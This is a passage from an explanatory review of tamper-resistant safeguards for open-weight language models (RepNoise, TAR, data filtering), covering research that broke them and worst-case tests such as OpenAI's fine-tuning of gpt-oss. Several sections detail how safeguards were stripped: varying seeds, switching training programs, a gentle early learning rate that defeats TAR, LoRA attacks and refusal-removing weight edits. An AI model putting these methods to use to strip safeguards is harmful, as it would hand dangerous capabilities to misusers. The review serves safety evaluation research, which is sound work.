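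A safe that holds for 15 minutes is useful because an alarm may bring someone before the time is up. The comparison with models is limited because nobody interrupts an attacker who is working on a downloaded copy, and if one attempt ruins that copy, the attacker can start again with another. A rating for a model could therefore indicate roughly what resources an attack would take, but it couldn't show that the attacker would run out of time.

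### The precedent from image recognition

Qi and colleagues worry that research on open-weight safeguards will repeat the history of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have proposed many defences, and others have repeatedly broken them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference whose inventors claimed they worked even against an attacker with full access to the classifier. They broke six completely and one partially while keeping to the limits the inventors had set, such as how much an attacker could change each pixel. On its own, each of the six left the classifier with an accuracy of 9% or less on attacked images.

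Standard attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. All seven defences made the gradient incorrect, random or too extreme to use, so these attacks failed, but the images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found them by replacing the part of the defence that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation, by averaging over the randomness, or by restating the problem in a form that kept the gradient usable.

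The remaining two defences relied on adversarial training, which means training a classifier to label attacked images correctly. One of them still had 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its inventors' claims.

They also published five warning signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradients. One is that random search finds adversarial images where a gradient-based attack finds none. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a defence can show none of the signs and still be weak.

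Almost no defences came with tests against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to see whether the improved testing had produced better defences. They broke all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a classifier with no defence.

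Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than those the developers had used. Many developers had taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Others had designed the attack to maximise a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

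They picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. They also say some of the underlying techniques may have merit. But nearly all the inventors had tried to test their defences properly, and conference reviewers had accepted the work. This is strong evidence that researchers can follow good practice and still overrate their own defences.

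### How far the precedent applies

Nicholas Carlini is an author of both of these retests and of Qi and colleagues' paper, so his judgment influences much of the comparison. The older results don't depend on it, because Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences, and every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making the attacker's training unstable at the start, while the knowledge remains in the model. If they are right, TAR would closely resemble the seven defences that disrupted the gradient without removing the adversarial images.

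Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that open-weight safeguards are an even harder problem than adversarial images. An attacker can change only the input to an image classifier, but can also change an open-weight model itself. The number of values to search over is often 1,000 times larger, and the tester has more settings to get wrong. Image researchers also set a simple limit on the attacker, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 parts in 255. The limit was artificial, but it let them compare defences on equal terms and sometimes prove that one worked. No natural equivalent exists for changes to a language model, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar proofs without one.

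Rando and colleagues are also not persuaded that language models are easier to protect than image classifiers. The argument that they might be is that a classifier has to label every image correctly, whereas a safeguard only has to prevent certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that a model can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

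The 2018 results are somewhat encouraging for builders because the approach that held up, training against attacks, is also the basis of TAR. But adversarial training for images searches for nearly the worst attack within a small, fixed range. TAR trains against a sample of short attacks from a range with no clear boundary, so its protection is less likely to extend to attacks outside the sample.

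The precedent is least relevant to filtered pretraining data. A classifier that mislabels an altered picture of a cat can usually recognise cats, and the attack exploits a flaw in how it does so. A model trained on filtered data has little hidden knowledge for an attack to expose. The history of image defences is therefore a good reason to distrust builders' own tests of RepNoise and TAR, but only weak evidence that nobody can build a durable safeguard.

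### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

If a safeguard might not last, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without it. Most developers have tested only the version they release, often by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a test of a tampered model for OpenAI. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers fine-tuned a nearly finished copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

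The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the desired answers. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero, while the model kept its general ability. For biology, they also trained the model on specialist tasks and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises using real software tools.

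They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by little:

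- On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, it was about level with Kimi K2.
- On finding errors in published laboratory protocols, it was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528, but below the human expert baseline.
- On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the differences from the other open-weight models were within the margin of error.
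- On a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, it was clearly ahead of the other open-weight models, but so was gpt-oss before the extra training.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Results on the written questions about biological threats show why testing only the released version can mislead. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who saw only the first score could not have judged how much the model knew.

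Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where the model had to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too early.

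Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Some flaws in the comparison make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was relative to other open-weight models. For example, the researchers did not fine-tune those other models, so their true limits were probably higher than their scores. Other flaws make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was, because the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and a real attacker might find a better method. The results also apply only to models available in the summer of 2025.

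Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another problem with comparing a new model to those already available. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total risk becomes severe. They therefore recommend also considering a model's absolute level of danger.

Their study also included a rough test of limiting biology data in pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology text from the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, but had not made the same reduction for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, they did about equally well on biology. This looks less promising than O'Brien and colleagues' results, but halving the use of some datasets is much milder than the strictest filter O'Brien and colleagues tested. They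 also compared models trained for the purpose, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may have differed in many other ways.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software that lets other developers run a simpler test of this kind. The researchers, who work at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed.

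The toolkit estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by the share of openly harmful requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference between this figure before and after someone removes the safeguards:

gap = (accuracy after × compliance after) − (accuracy before × compliance before)

Suppose tampering raises a model's compliance from 5% to 95% but leaves its accuracy on the WMDP questions at 85%. Its score rises from about 0.04 to 0.81, so the gap is 0.77.

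Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. To remove the safeguards, they used fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless examples, and a direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusals without training. For the Llama models, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance with harmful requests rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. The gap between the original and tampered models widened with size in both families.

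Most of the original models scored below 0.05 because they refused nearly everything, so their scores were a poor measure of their knowledge. Removing refusals exposed that knowledge, and the gap widened because larger models had more of it. A developer deciding whether to release a large model therefore has a strong reason not to rely on tests of the version that refuses.

The score itself is crude. A model that does well on WMDP might do worse on truly dangerous questions. A model that complied with every request but answered WMDP at random would score 0.25 despite having no useful knowledge. The score also doesn't reflect some damage from tampering. Fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, as graded by another language model, but hardly changed their WMDP accuracy. The direct edit caused no such loss.

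### What measuring the tampered model leaves open

A developer can use these tests to decide whether to release a model, but they don't show whether a particular safeguard is worth applying. The safety gap compares a model with a stripped copy of itself. A model that never had a safeguard has a gap of zero, and so does one whose safeguard nobody managed to remove. A large gap can mean that refusals work well until someone removes them. To judge a safeguard, the tester still needs to compare the attacked model with an attacked model that never had the safeguard, and to record how much effort each attack took. Two stripped models may get the same score even if one safeguard took minutes to remove and the other took months of expensive work.

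Dombrowski and colleagues tested only models with ordinary refusal training, none with a tamper-resistant safeguard. Their results therefore support building better safeguards but don't show whether RepNoise, TAR or filtering would be good enough.

These tests are also vulnerable to the problem that Qi and colleagues identified. A tester who fine-tunes the model badly will underestimate what it can do, and the developer may release it because of that mistake. OpenAI reduced this risk by using its best internal training methods, but the highest score it found is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

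If a tampered model turns out to be too dangerous, the developer must either withhold the model or find a safeguard that lasts. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level. They say that continuing to release models safely will probably require new approaches, such as preventing users from training a model for certain tasks. Henderson and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues have been trying to do this, so developers who test tampered models will still need reliable tests of safeguards.

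### Where the three positions part

Researchers who build safeguards, critics of their tests, and those who measure the tampered model disagree on four questions:

1. **Does a safeguard fail if only some attack runs succeed?** Builders have often reported single runs or averages. Qi and colleagues give most weight to the attacker's best result, and a release decision depends on the most dangerous model that any run produces.
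2. **How strong and varied must the test attacks be?** Builders set limits on the attacker and test a selection of attacks within them. Qi and colleagues want a thorough search within those limits, including attacks designed for the particular safeguard. Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker a budget far beyond most individuals' means.
3. **What does a low score show about what the model still knows?** Builders have taken low scores after an attack as evidence that the knowledge is gone or out of reach. Qi and colleagues think it may still be there, and for a release decision the score means little until someone has tried hard to raise it.
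4. **How much does the safeguard change the rest of the model?** Tamirisa and colleagues accept some loss of general ability as the price of protection. Qi and colleagues argue that the usual tests miss much of the damage, while tests of a tampered model's dangerous abilities do not measure what the safeguard costs ordinary users.

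## Whether a safeguard fails when only some attack runs succeed

A fine-tuning attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next even if the attacker changes nothing but the random seed. A tester who runs the attack once may see it fail and conclude that the safeguard works. Qi and colleagues found this variation in attacks on the safeguards RepNoise and TAR. How much the variation matters depends on how often the attacks succeed, how many times an attacker can try, and whether the safeguard is meant to stop deliberate misuse or accidents.

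### Repeating the builders' own attacks

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise using the model that Rosati and colleagues had released, with the original code, settings, data and harmfulness classifier. The original code did not shuffle the training examples and always picked the most likely next token when generating answers, so every repetition of an attack gave the same result. With this setup, Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores.

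Qi and colleagues then turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times with different seeds, on both the RepNoise model and the ordinary Llama-2-7B-chat. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five RepNoise models scored almost the same as the ordinary model did after the attack. Rosati and colleagues had tested all three learning rates and reported them as safe.

The published scores were still within the range of the new ones. They were between 0.08 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so at those two learning rates they must have been near the bottom of a wide range. Rosati and colleagues had reported a real result, but one of the better ones their safeguard could produce.

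The TAR rerun had a similar design. Qi and colleagues used the original code to run three of the original attacks five times each. Each attack adjusts all the model's weights for 1,000 steps. At the request of TAR's builders, they used the second version of the biosecurity model, which the builders had retrained after finding a problem with their data. In the published results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded, raising accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to about 45%.

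For each of the three attacks, the best of the five reruns scored above 60%. The model scored 28.1% with the safeguard before any attack and 71.1% without the safeguard, so an attack that reaches 60% recovers about 74% of the 43 points that the safeguard suppressed. The published figures again fell within the range of the five runs. For two of the attacks, the same settings could leave the model close to guessing or restore most of its accuracy, depending on the order of the examples.

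Qi and colleagues consulted both teams to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly, so a mistake in the reruns is less likely to explain the difference. The difference also didn't depend on a cleverer attack, so an attacker could have done the same thing by running the program again.

### How a software library fixed the order of the data

Rosati and colleagues had left shuffling off. Tamirisa and colleagues had turned it on, but their test attacks still varied less than they expected because of a software fault.

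In a training program, a component called a sampler decides the order of the examples, normally at random using a seed the user chooses. Tamirisa and colleagues also used a Hugging Face library that prepares training to run on several processors at once. Qi and colleagues found that when this library handled the data, it could replace the random sampler with one that read the examples in sequence, or keep the random sampler but give it a default seed instead of the user's. They avoided both problems by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the library.

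Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the library had overridden their seeds with a default one. As a result, their original test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training.

This matters more for TAR than for most safeguards because TAR's training consists largely of simulated attacks. If the test attacks present the examples in the same order as the simulated ones, they mainly show that the safeguard resists attacks like those it was trained on. They don't show how it handles a new order, which almost any real attacker would use. The test attacks ran for much longer than the simulated ones, so they were not simple copies, but the overlap made them easier to resist than they appeared.

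Repeating the attacks would not have exposed the fault. A tester could have entered five different seeds, got the same order of examples each time, and taken the nearly identical results as a sign that the safeguard was stable. Testers therefore need to check that the order changes between runs before trusting repeated results.

### The narrower claim for TAR

In the revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accept that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the data. They ran one 1,000-step attack five times with different seeds and tracked the attacker's loss, which falls as the model learns the hazardous text. The loss stayed high for about 500 steps in all five runs, then diverged between them.

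They report that nearly all the attacks they tried followed this pattern, with the safeguard resisting consistently for 500 steps. They therefore narrowed their claim of resistance from thousands of steps to hundreds. Their new evaluation uses 26 attacks of 500 steps, each run with three seeds, instead of 28 attacks of mostly 1,000 steps. Average accuracy on the biosecurity questions after these attacks was 35.2%, compared with 31.3% in the first version.

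The retrained model also started from a higher score, 28.1% instead of 24.0%. Relative to that starting score, the new attacks recovered (35.2 − 28.1) / (70.5 − 28.1), or about 17%, of what the safeguard had suppressed, while the old ones recovered about 16%. Despite the similar figures, the new result is weaker because most of the new attacks had half as many steps.

Resistance for 500 steps is still a large improvement on ordinary unlearning. When Tamirisa and colleagues ran a similar attack on a model protected by an older unlearning method, the loss took under 20 steps to fall to the level associated with recovered knowledge. Simulated attacks of 64 steps therefore seem to produce protection that lasts several times as long.

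It is unclear whether this would stop a real attacker. The first version of the paper described a realistic attacker as one who fine-tunes for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, but the attacks in the revised version run for fewer than 1,000. The revised claim is better supported than the original, but it covers an attacker who stops early for no obvious reason.

*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis at MIT, provides further evidence that TAR's results vary. Zhang attacked TAR with full fine-tuning and with methods that train only a small number of parameters. TAR made tampering harder than it was on a model without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others. Zhang regards this as a critical security risk because a single success may be enough for someone to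 misuse the model.

### Variation in ordinary models

Some variation between runs is normal, even for models that nobody has made hard to train. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this variation for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They studied cases where an ordinary user accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

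They used two small open-weight models, Meta's with 1 billion parameters and Mistral's with 7 billion, and two general question-and-answer datasets. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with five different seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, which produced 100 models. They made 50 more by training the Meta model on its own answers to the same questions. They then tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

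For every seed, fine-tuning on the original collections made both models comply with more harmful requests, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, the Meta model complied with 73% of the 440 requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

Some of that difference may have arisen during testing. In this comparison, the models generated their words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, so the same model could refuse a request once and comply the next time. Fraser and colleagues ran the whole test five times on one fine-tuned model and got a different score each time. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked to write abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned model criticised the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

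A tester who trains only one model for each condition could therefore mistake chance for a real difference. For example, the Meta models gave more harmful answers on average when word choice was more random. But the ranges across the five seeds overlapped considerably, so a tester with one seed might have found the opposite.

A nine-point difference between seeds is also about as large as some reported benefits of safeguards. For example, TAR's refusal version reduced compliance after attack by 8.6 points. That figure comes from a different test and a larger model, and it is a difference between averages over five attacks, so it should vary less than a difference between single runs. Still, it is hard to be confident in a benefit of that size without knowing how much the scores vary between seeds.

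Attacks on TAR's biosecurity version could succeed or fail depending on the random seed. With an ordinary model, fine-tuning did some damage whatever the seed, and only the amount varied. This difference is plausible for a safeguard that works by disrupting the attacker's training, since small differences between runs may determine whether the training recovers. The training program also affects how often it recovers.

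### What a handful of runs can show

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time someone runs it, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that fails in most runs can still be quite reliable for someone who can repeat it. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵), 89% in ten, and 99% in twenty.

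Builders and critics can therefore both report their results honestly and still disagree. A builder who runs this attack once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. If the builder tries three such attacks once each, the chance that all three fail is still 51%. A critic who then runs each attack five times will probably break the safeguard with at least one of them, but that doesn't show that the builder made an error.

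Testers usually have the reverse problem. They have seen n failures and want to know how high the true success rate could still be. The usual answer, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Number of runs, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
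| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

One failed run is almost no evidence that an attack is unreliable. If an attack fails five times out of five, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still 45%, and it takes 29 straight failures to bring that limit below 10%. The revised TAR evaluation ran each attack three times, so for any attack that failed all three, considered on its own, the limit is 63%.

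If several attacks differ only slightly and all of them fail in every run, each attack's failures are some evidence that the others don't have high success rates either. But a tester can't count all the runs as repeats of a single attack, because small changes to an attack sometimes have large effects.

Running an attack 29 times is often practical. The 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which are slightly smaller than the TAR model, took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. At that speed, 29 attacks of 1,000 steps would take about two days. Running each of the 26 attacks in the revised TAR evaluation 29 times would take much longer. Even at 500 steps each, the 754 runs would take nearly four weeks on the same two processors.

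A tester who only wants to know whether a safeguard can fail may need fewer runs, because one clear success shows that it can. It makes sense to run each attack a few times, stop if a run succeeds, and save longer series of runs for attacks that seem close to working. Similarly, Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers of research papers to consider that five runs of one model may be more informative than single runs of five models.

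One success proves that an attack can work but gives little information about how often it does. If exactly one of five runs succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.5% to 72%. The reruns by Qi and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against the claim that RepNoise and TAR reliably resist these attacks, but much weaker evidence of how many attempts an attacker would need.

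An attack's success rate, p, matters for the builders' argument that safeguards make attacks take more time and money. An attacker needs 1/p runs on average to get one success, which means five runs if the attack works 20% of the time and 100 if it works 1% of the time. When one run takes a couple of hours, five runs are a small obstacle, but 100 might deter some people, especially if each run required expensive hardware or data. Making an attack less reliable is therefore a real benefit of a safeguard, and testers can measure it, but they need more than five runs to do so.

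The attacker also has to recognise which run succeeded. This is easy for the knowledge that WMDP covers, because the questions are public. Confirming that a model gives correct instructions for something dangerous would be harder, and an attacker without the expertise to check might pick a copy of the model from a failed run.

All these calculations apply to one attack on one released copy of a model. They also require the tester to define success before seeing the results, since a run that reaches 45% accuracy could count as a success or a failure. They don't show what would happen if the developer applied the same safeguard again, because that training also involves chance and could produce a copy that is easier or harder to attack.

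### Averages over many similar attacks

A test can understate the risk by chance. It can also do so by averaging results over different attacks, because a low average can include attacks that work every time.

In the first evaluation of TAR, the average over 28 attacks was 31.3%, although the two that used LoRA largely broke the safeguard. Suppose that each of those two brought the model back to 60%. The other 26 must then have averaged

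(28 × 31.3 − 2 × 60) / 26 = 29.1%

Leaving out the two successful attacks would have lowered the published average by only about two points. Even if both had restored the model's full 70.5%, the other 26 would have averaged 28.3%, compared with 31.3% for all 28. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether every attack recovered a little knowledge or a few recovered nearly all of it.

The average also depends on how many versions of each attack the tester includes, and 20 of the 28 attacks already shared a dataset. Adding 72 more attacks that failed like the others, for a total of 100, would have lowered the average to 29.7%. The safeguard would have looked slightly better but been just as easy to remove.

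Qi and colleagues point out that a proper average should take account of such clusters. One simple way is to average within each kind of attack first, and then across kinds. With the same assumed score of 60% for LoRA, the choice makes a large difference:

| Way of summarising the same 28 attacks | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|
| Average over all attacks | 31.3% |
| Average of two groups, full fine-tuning and LoRA | 44.6% |
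| Highest score | 60% |

Grouping attacks is an improvement, but testers still have to decide which ones belong together. If they grouped by dataset instead, the two LoRA attacks would fall into the largest group and no longer show up separately.

An average would be easier to defend if its weights reflected how often attackers use each method. LoRA would then count for much more than two parts in 28, since Hossain and colleagues note that it is one of the techniques that let people tamper with models using few resources. But nobody has good data on how attackers choose their methods. Attackers would also switch methods once they learned what worked, so past frequencies would soon be out of date.

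In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues disclose that TAR does not resist the two LoRA attacks, chart the result of each attack, and predict that further work could easily fix the problem. But in the main table and the summary they emphasise the average and the 5,000-step result, which are the figures other people are most likely to repeat.

The revised evaluation has a similar structure. Twenty of its 26 attacks use the same dataset, and two use LoRA. It averages each attack over three seeds before averaging over attacks, which can also hide a success. If an attack leaves the model at 28% in two runs and restores it to 60% in the third, the attack's reported score is 38.7%, which looks like a partial recovery even though the attacker has a model that scores 60%.

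The overall average of 35.2% is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that all 78 runs recovered about 17% of the suppressed accuracy, or that 13 recovered all of it and 65 recovered none. The second possibility would be far worse for a developer trying to keep the knowledge from attackers.

### When to report the worst case and when the average

Qi and colleagues recommend repeating each attack with several seeds and reporting the worst result for the safeguard, because defenders cannot control which seeds attackers use.

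The case for worst-case reporting is even stronger when many people can try an attack. Suppose an attack works only 1% of the time, and 100 people each run it once. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that person shares the altered weights, the others can use them too.

RepNoise and TAR are both meant to stop deliberate misuse, so their main claims should be judged by the worst case. By that standard, RepNoise fails at two of the three learning rates at which its original paper reported success, and TAR fails against full fine-tuning for 1,000 steps. Changing the order of the data has not refuted TAR's narrower claim of resistance for 500 steps, but three runs per attack are too few to rule out occasional failures.

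For accidents, the average across runs is more useful, because an ordinary user usually fine-tunes a model once, with whatever seed the program supplies. Tamirisa and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning two TAR models on economics text, and both safeguards held. The biosecurity version's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on hazardous biology. The chemistry version's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.8% on economics and fell slightly on hazardous chemistry.

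Even when fine-tuning weakens a safeguard by accident, the average should be reported with a measure of spread. Fine-tuning that slightly weakens the refusals of every user's model could produce the same average as fine-tuning that leaves most models unchanged but completely removes the refusals of one in twenty. The developer might accept the first result, but in the second case some users would be running an unsafe product without knowing it.

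Averages are also better for comparing two safeguards, because the worst result depends heavily on how many times the tester tries. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 10% of runs. A tester who attacks the first one five times has a 41% chance of seeing a failure, and a tester who attacks the second one twenty times has an 88% chance. If both report only the worst result, the safeguard that was tested more will probably look weaker, which would give builders a reason to test as little as possible.

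This is a fair objection to reporting the worst result alone, but it doesn't justify going back to averages for security claims. Testers can run each attack the same number of times on both safeguards and state that number. They can also report the share of runs that succeed, which doesn't tend to rise with more testing and lets readers estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. If they publish every run's score, developers can calculate the average if they're worried about accidents or look at the highest score if they're worried about attackers.

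## How strong and how varied the test attacks must be

Repeating an attack shows how reliable that attack is, but not whether a better one exists. A safeguard can pass a test because the tester's training program had a fault, because the tester chose poor settings, or because the test left out a kind of attack that would have worked. Qi and colleagues found problems like these in the published tests of RepNoise and TAR. Hossain and colleagues have tried to avoid them by automating the search for strong attacks.

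### The same attack in another training program

The RepNoise and TAR teams each wrote their own program for fine-tuning the safeguarded model. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a standard Hugging Face program that a large community has used and improved for years. For RepNoise, they kept the same released model, settings and data. The attacks became more consistent and more successful, leaving the RepNoise model about as harmful as the ordinary Llama-2-7B-chat. With the original program and shuffled data, only the most harmful of five runs had reached that level, and only at two of the three learning rates.

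The new program also computed the loss only on the answers, and it picked the attacked model's words partly at random, whereas the original test always picked the most likely word. The comparison therefore can't show how much each change contributed. But the ordinary model went through the same new procedure and came out like the RepNoise model, which is the evidence against RepNoise.

The standard program also generally made attacks on TAR steadier and more successful, even though in this case both programs computed the loss on the same parts of the text.

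A real attacker would probably use a standard training program, so safeguard builders who write their own need to show that it works at least as well. Running it on a model without the safeguard is a useful but insufficient check. RepNoise's original program passed that check, yet it was less effective than the standard program against the safeguarded model. A model made hard to train may need a better training program than an ordinary model does.

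### Faults in RepNoise's code

Qi and colleagues also found three faults in the code for the RepNoise tests. They don't estimate each fault's effect on the published scores, but the likely direction of that effect is fairly clear for one fault and partly clear for another.

The first fault is that the RepNoise attack code counted padding in the loss, along with the question and the answer. Padding consists of meaningless tokens that a training program adds to shorter examples so that all the examples it processes together have the same length. The program should ignore these tokens when it computes the loss. If an example has 20 tokens of question, 100 of answer and 280 of padding, the answer makes up only a quarter of the tokens the model is trained to predict. Learning to predict padding doesn't help a model answer harmful questions, so this fault probably weakened the attack and made the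 safeguard look stronger. The effect may have been modest, because the same code still worked well on the ordinary model.

The second fault was that 75.3% of the test questions, which should have been new to the model, also appeared in the data used for the safeguard's training and for the attack. An attack looks more successful if the attacker has trained on the test questions, which makes the safeguard look weaker. But a safeguard looks stronger if its builders trained it on those same questions. Only the first effect applies to the ordinary model, while both apply to the RepNoise model. The overlap may therefore have widened the gap between the two models, and that gap was the main evidence that RepNoise worked.

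To check whether their conclusion depended on the overlap, Qi and colleagues assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions. The two sets shared nothing with each other or with RepNoise's training data. Both came from the same family of datasets as that training data, because Rosati and colleagues had said that the safeguard might work only on similar data. After the attack, there was again no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the ordinary one. This rules out the overlap as the reason the safeguard failed. The rerun doesn't show how much the overlap had inflated the original scores, because it also used the standard training program.

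The third fault was in the choice of harmful examples. The BeaverTails dataset often contains the same question several times, with different answers and conflicting safety labels. Qi and colleagues think a majority vote is necessary to decide whether such an example is harmful, but the RepNoise code relied on each entry's own label. Some harmless material may therefore have ended up among the harmful examples. It would weaken the attack if it were in the attack data, making the safeguard look stronger. It would weaken the safeguard itself if it were in the safeguard's training data, and lower every model's scores if it were in the test questions. Together, these effects could raise or lower the safeguard's measured strength.

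None of these faults accounts for the failures described in the previous section. With all three still in the code, shuffling the data was enough to break RepNoise at two learning rates.

### Why TAR resisted some attacks

A safeguard may resist an attack because the attacker's training failed in a way the attacker could easily fix. To check whether this happened with TAR, Qi and colleagues recorded the attacker's loss and the size of the gradients, which the training program uses to calculate how to change the weights. In two of the attacks that TAR sometimes resisted, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model before it could learn anything.

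They then designed an attack that made smaller changes to the weights in the early steps. The jump in the loss largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. It needed about as much computation as the attacks that TAR had resisted. It worked even better with the standard training program.

This was an adaptive attack, because the testers designed it after studying how the safeguard worked. But it didn't require a new technique, as starting gently is a common way to stabilise training. An attacker who saw the loss jump might well try it without knowing anything about TAR.

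Tamirisa and colleagues present evidence that TAR works as they intended. They tracked one 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model and found that, for roughly the first 200 steps, the model gave nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. TAR's training rewards this outcome, although its simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps. The attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. The attacker's model had therefore learned very little of the hazardous text.

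Both findings can be true. TAR's training rewards weights that leave an attacker with useless predictions, and one way to do this is to make the attacker's first training steps go badly wrong. TAR met this objective against the 1,000-step attack, which was much longer than those in its training, but the gentler attack still recovered most of the suppressed accuracy.

Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR resists LoRA-type methods and unfamiliar learning rates unevenly because of which attacks were simulated in training. So both groups accept that TAR protects best against attacks similar to those simulated in its training. Tamirisa and colleagues expect to fix such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the training, as they did for one earlier attack. That may work for gentle starts too, but an attacker can then look for another setting that the training left out.

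A sudden jump in the attacker's loss is easy to see in the training records. If an attack fails after such a jump, the tester should stabilize the training and try again before crediting the safeguard.

### TamperBench: a search for the strongest attack

Qi and colleagues found a better attack by examining one safeguard closely. Hossain and colleagues instead used their TamperBench toolkit to search many combinations of settings automatically. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra safeguards, including TAR, and for these they used the weights released by the safeguards' inventors.

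Each model faced nine attacks:

- Two fine-tuned it on harmless text, one by changing all the weights and one with LoRA. These represent accidents.
- Two did the same with harmful examples.
- One used harmful examples translated into French, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in others.
- Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with wording designed to get around refusals.
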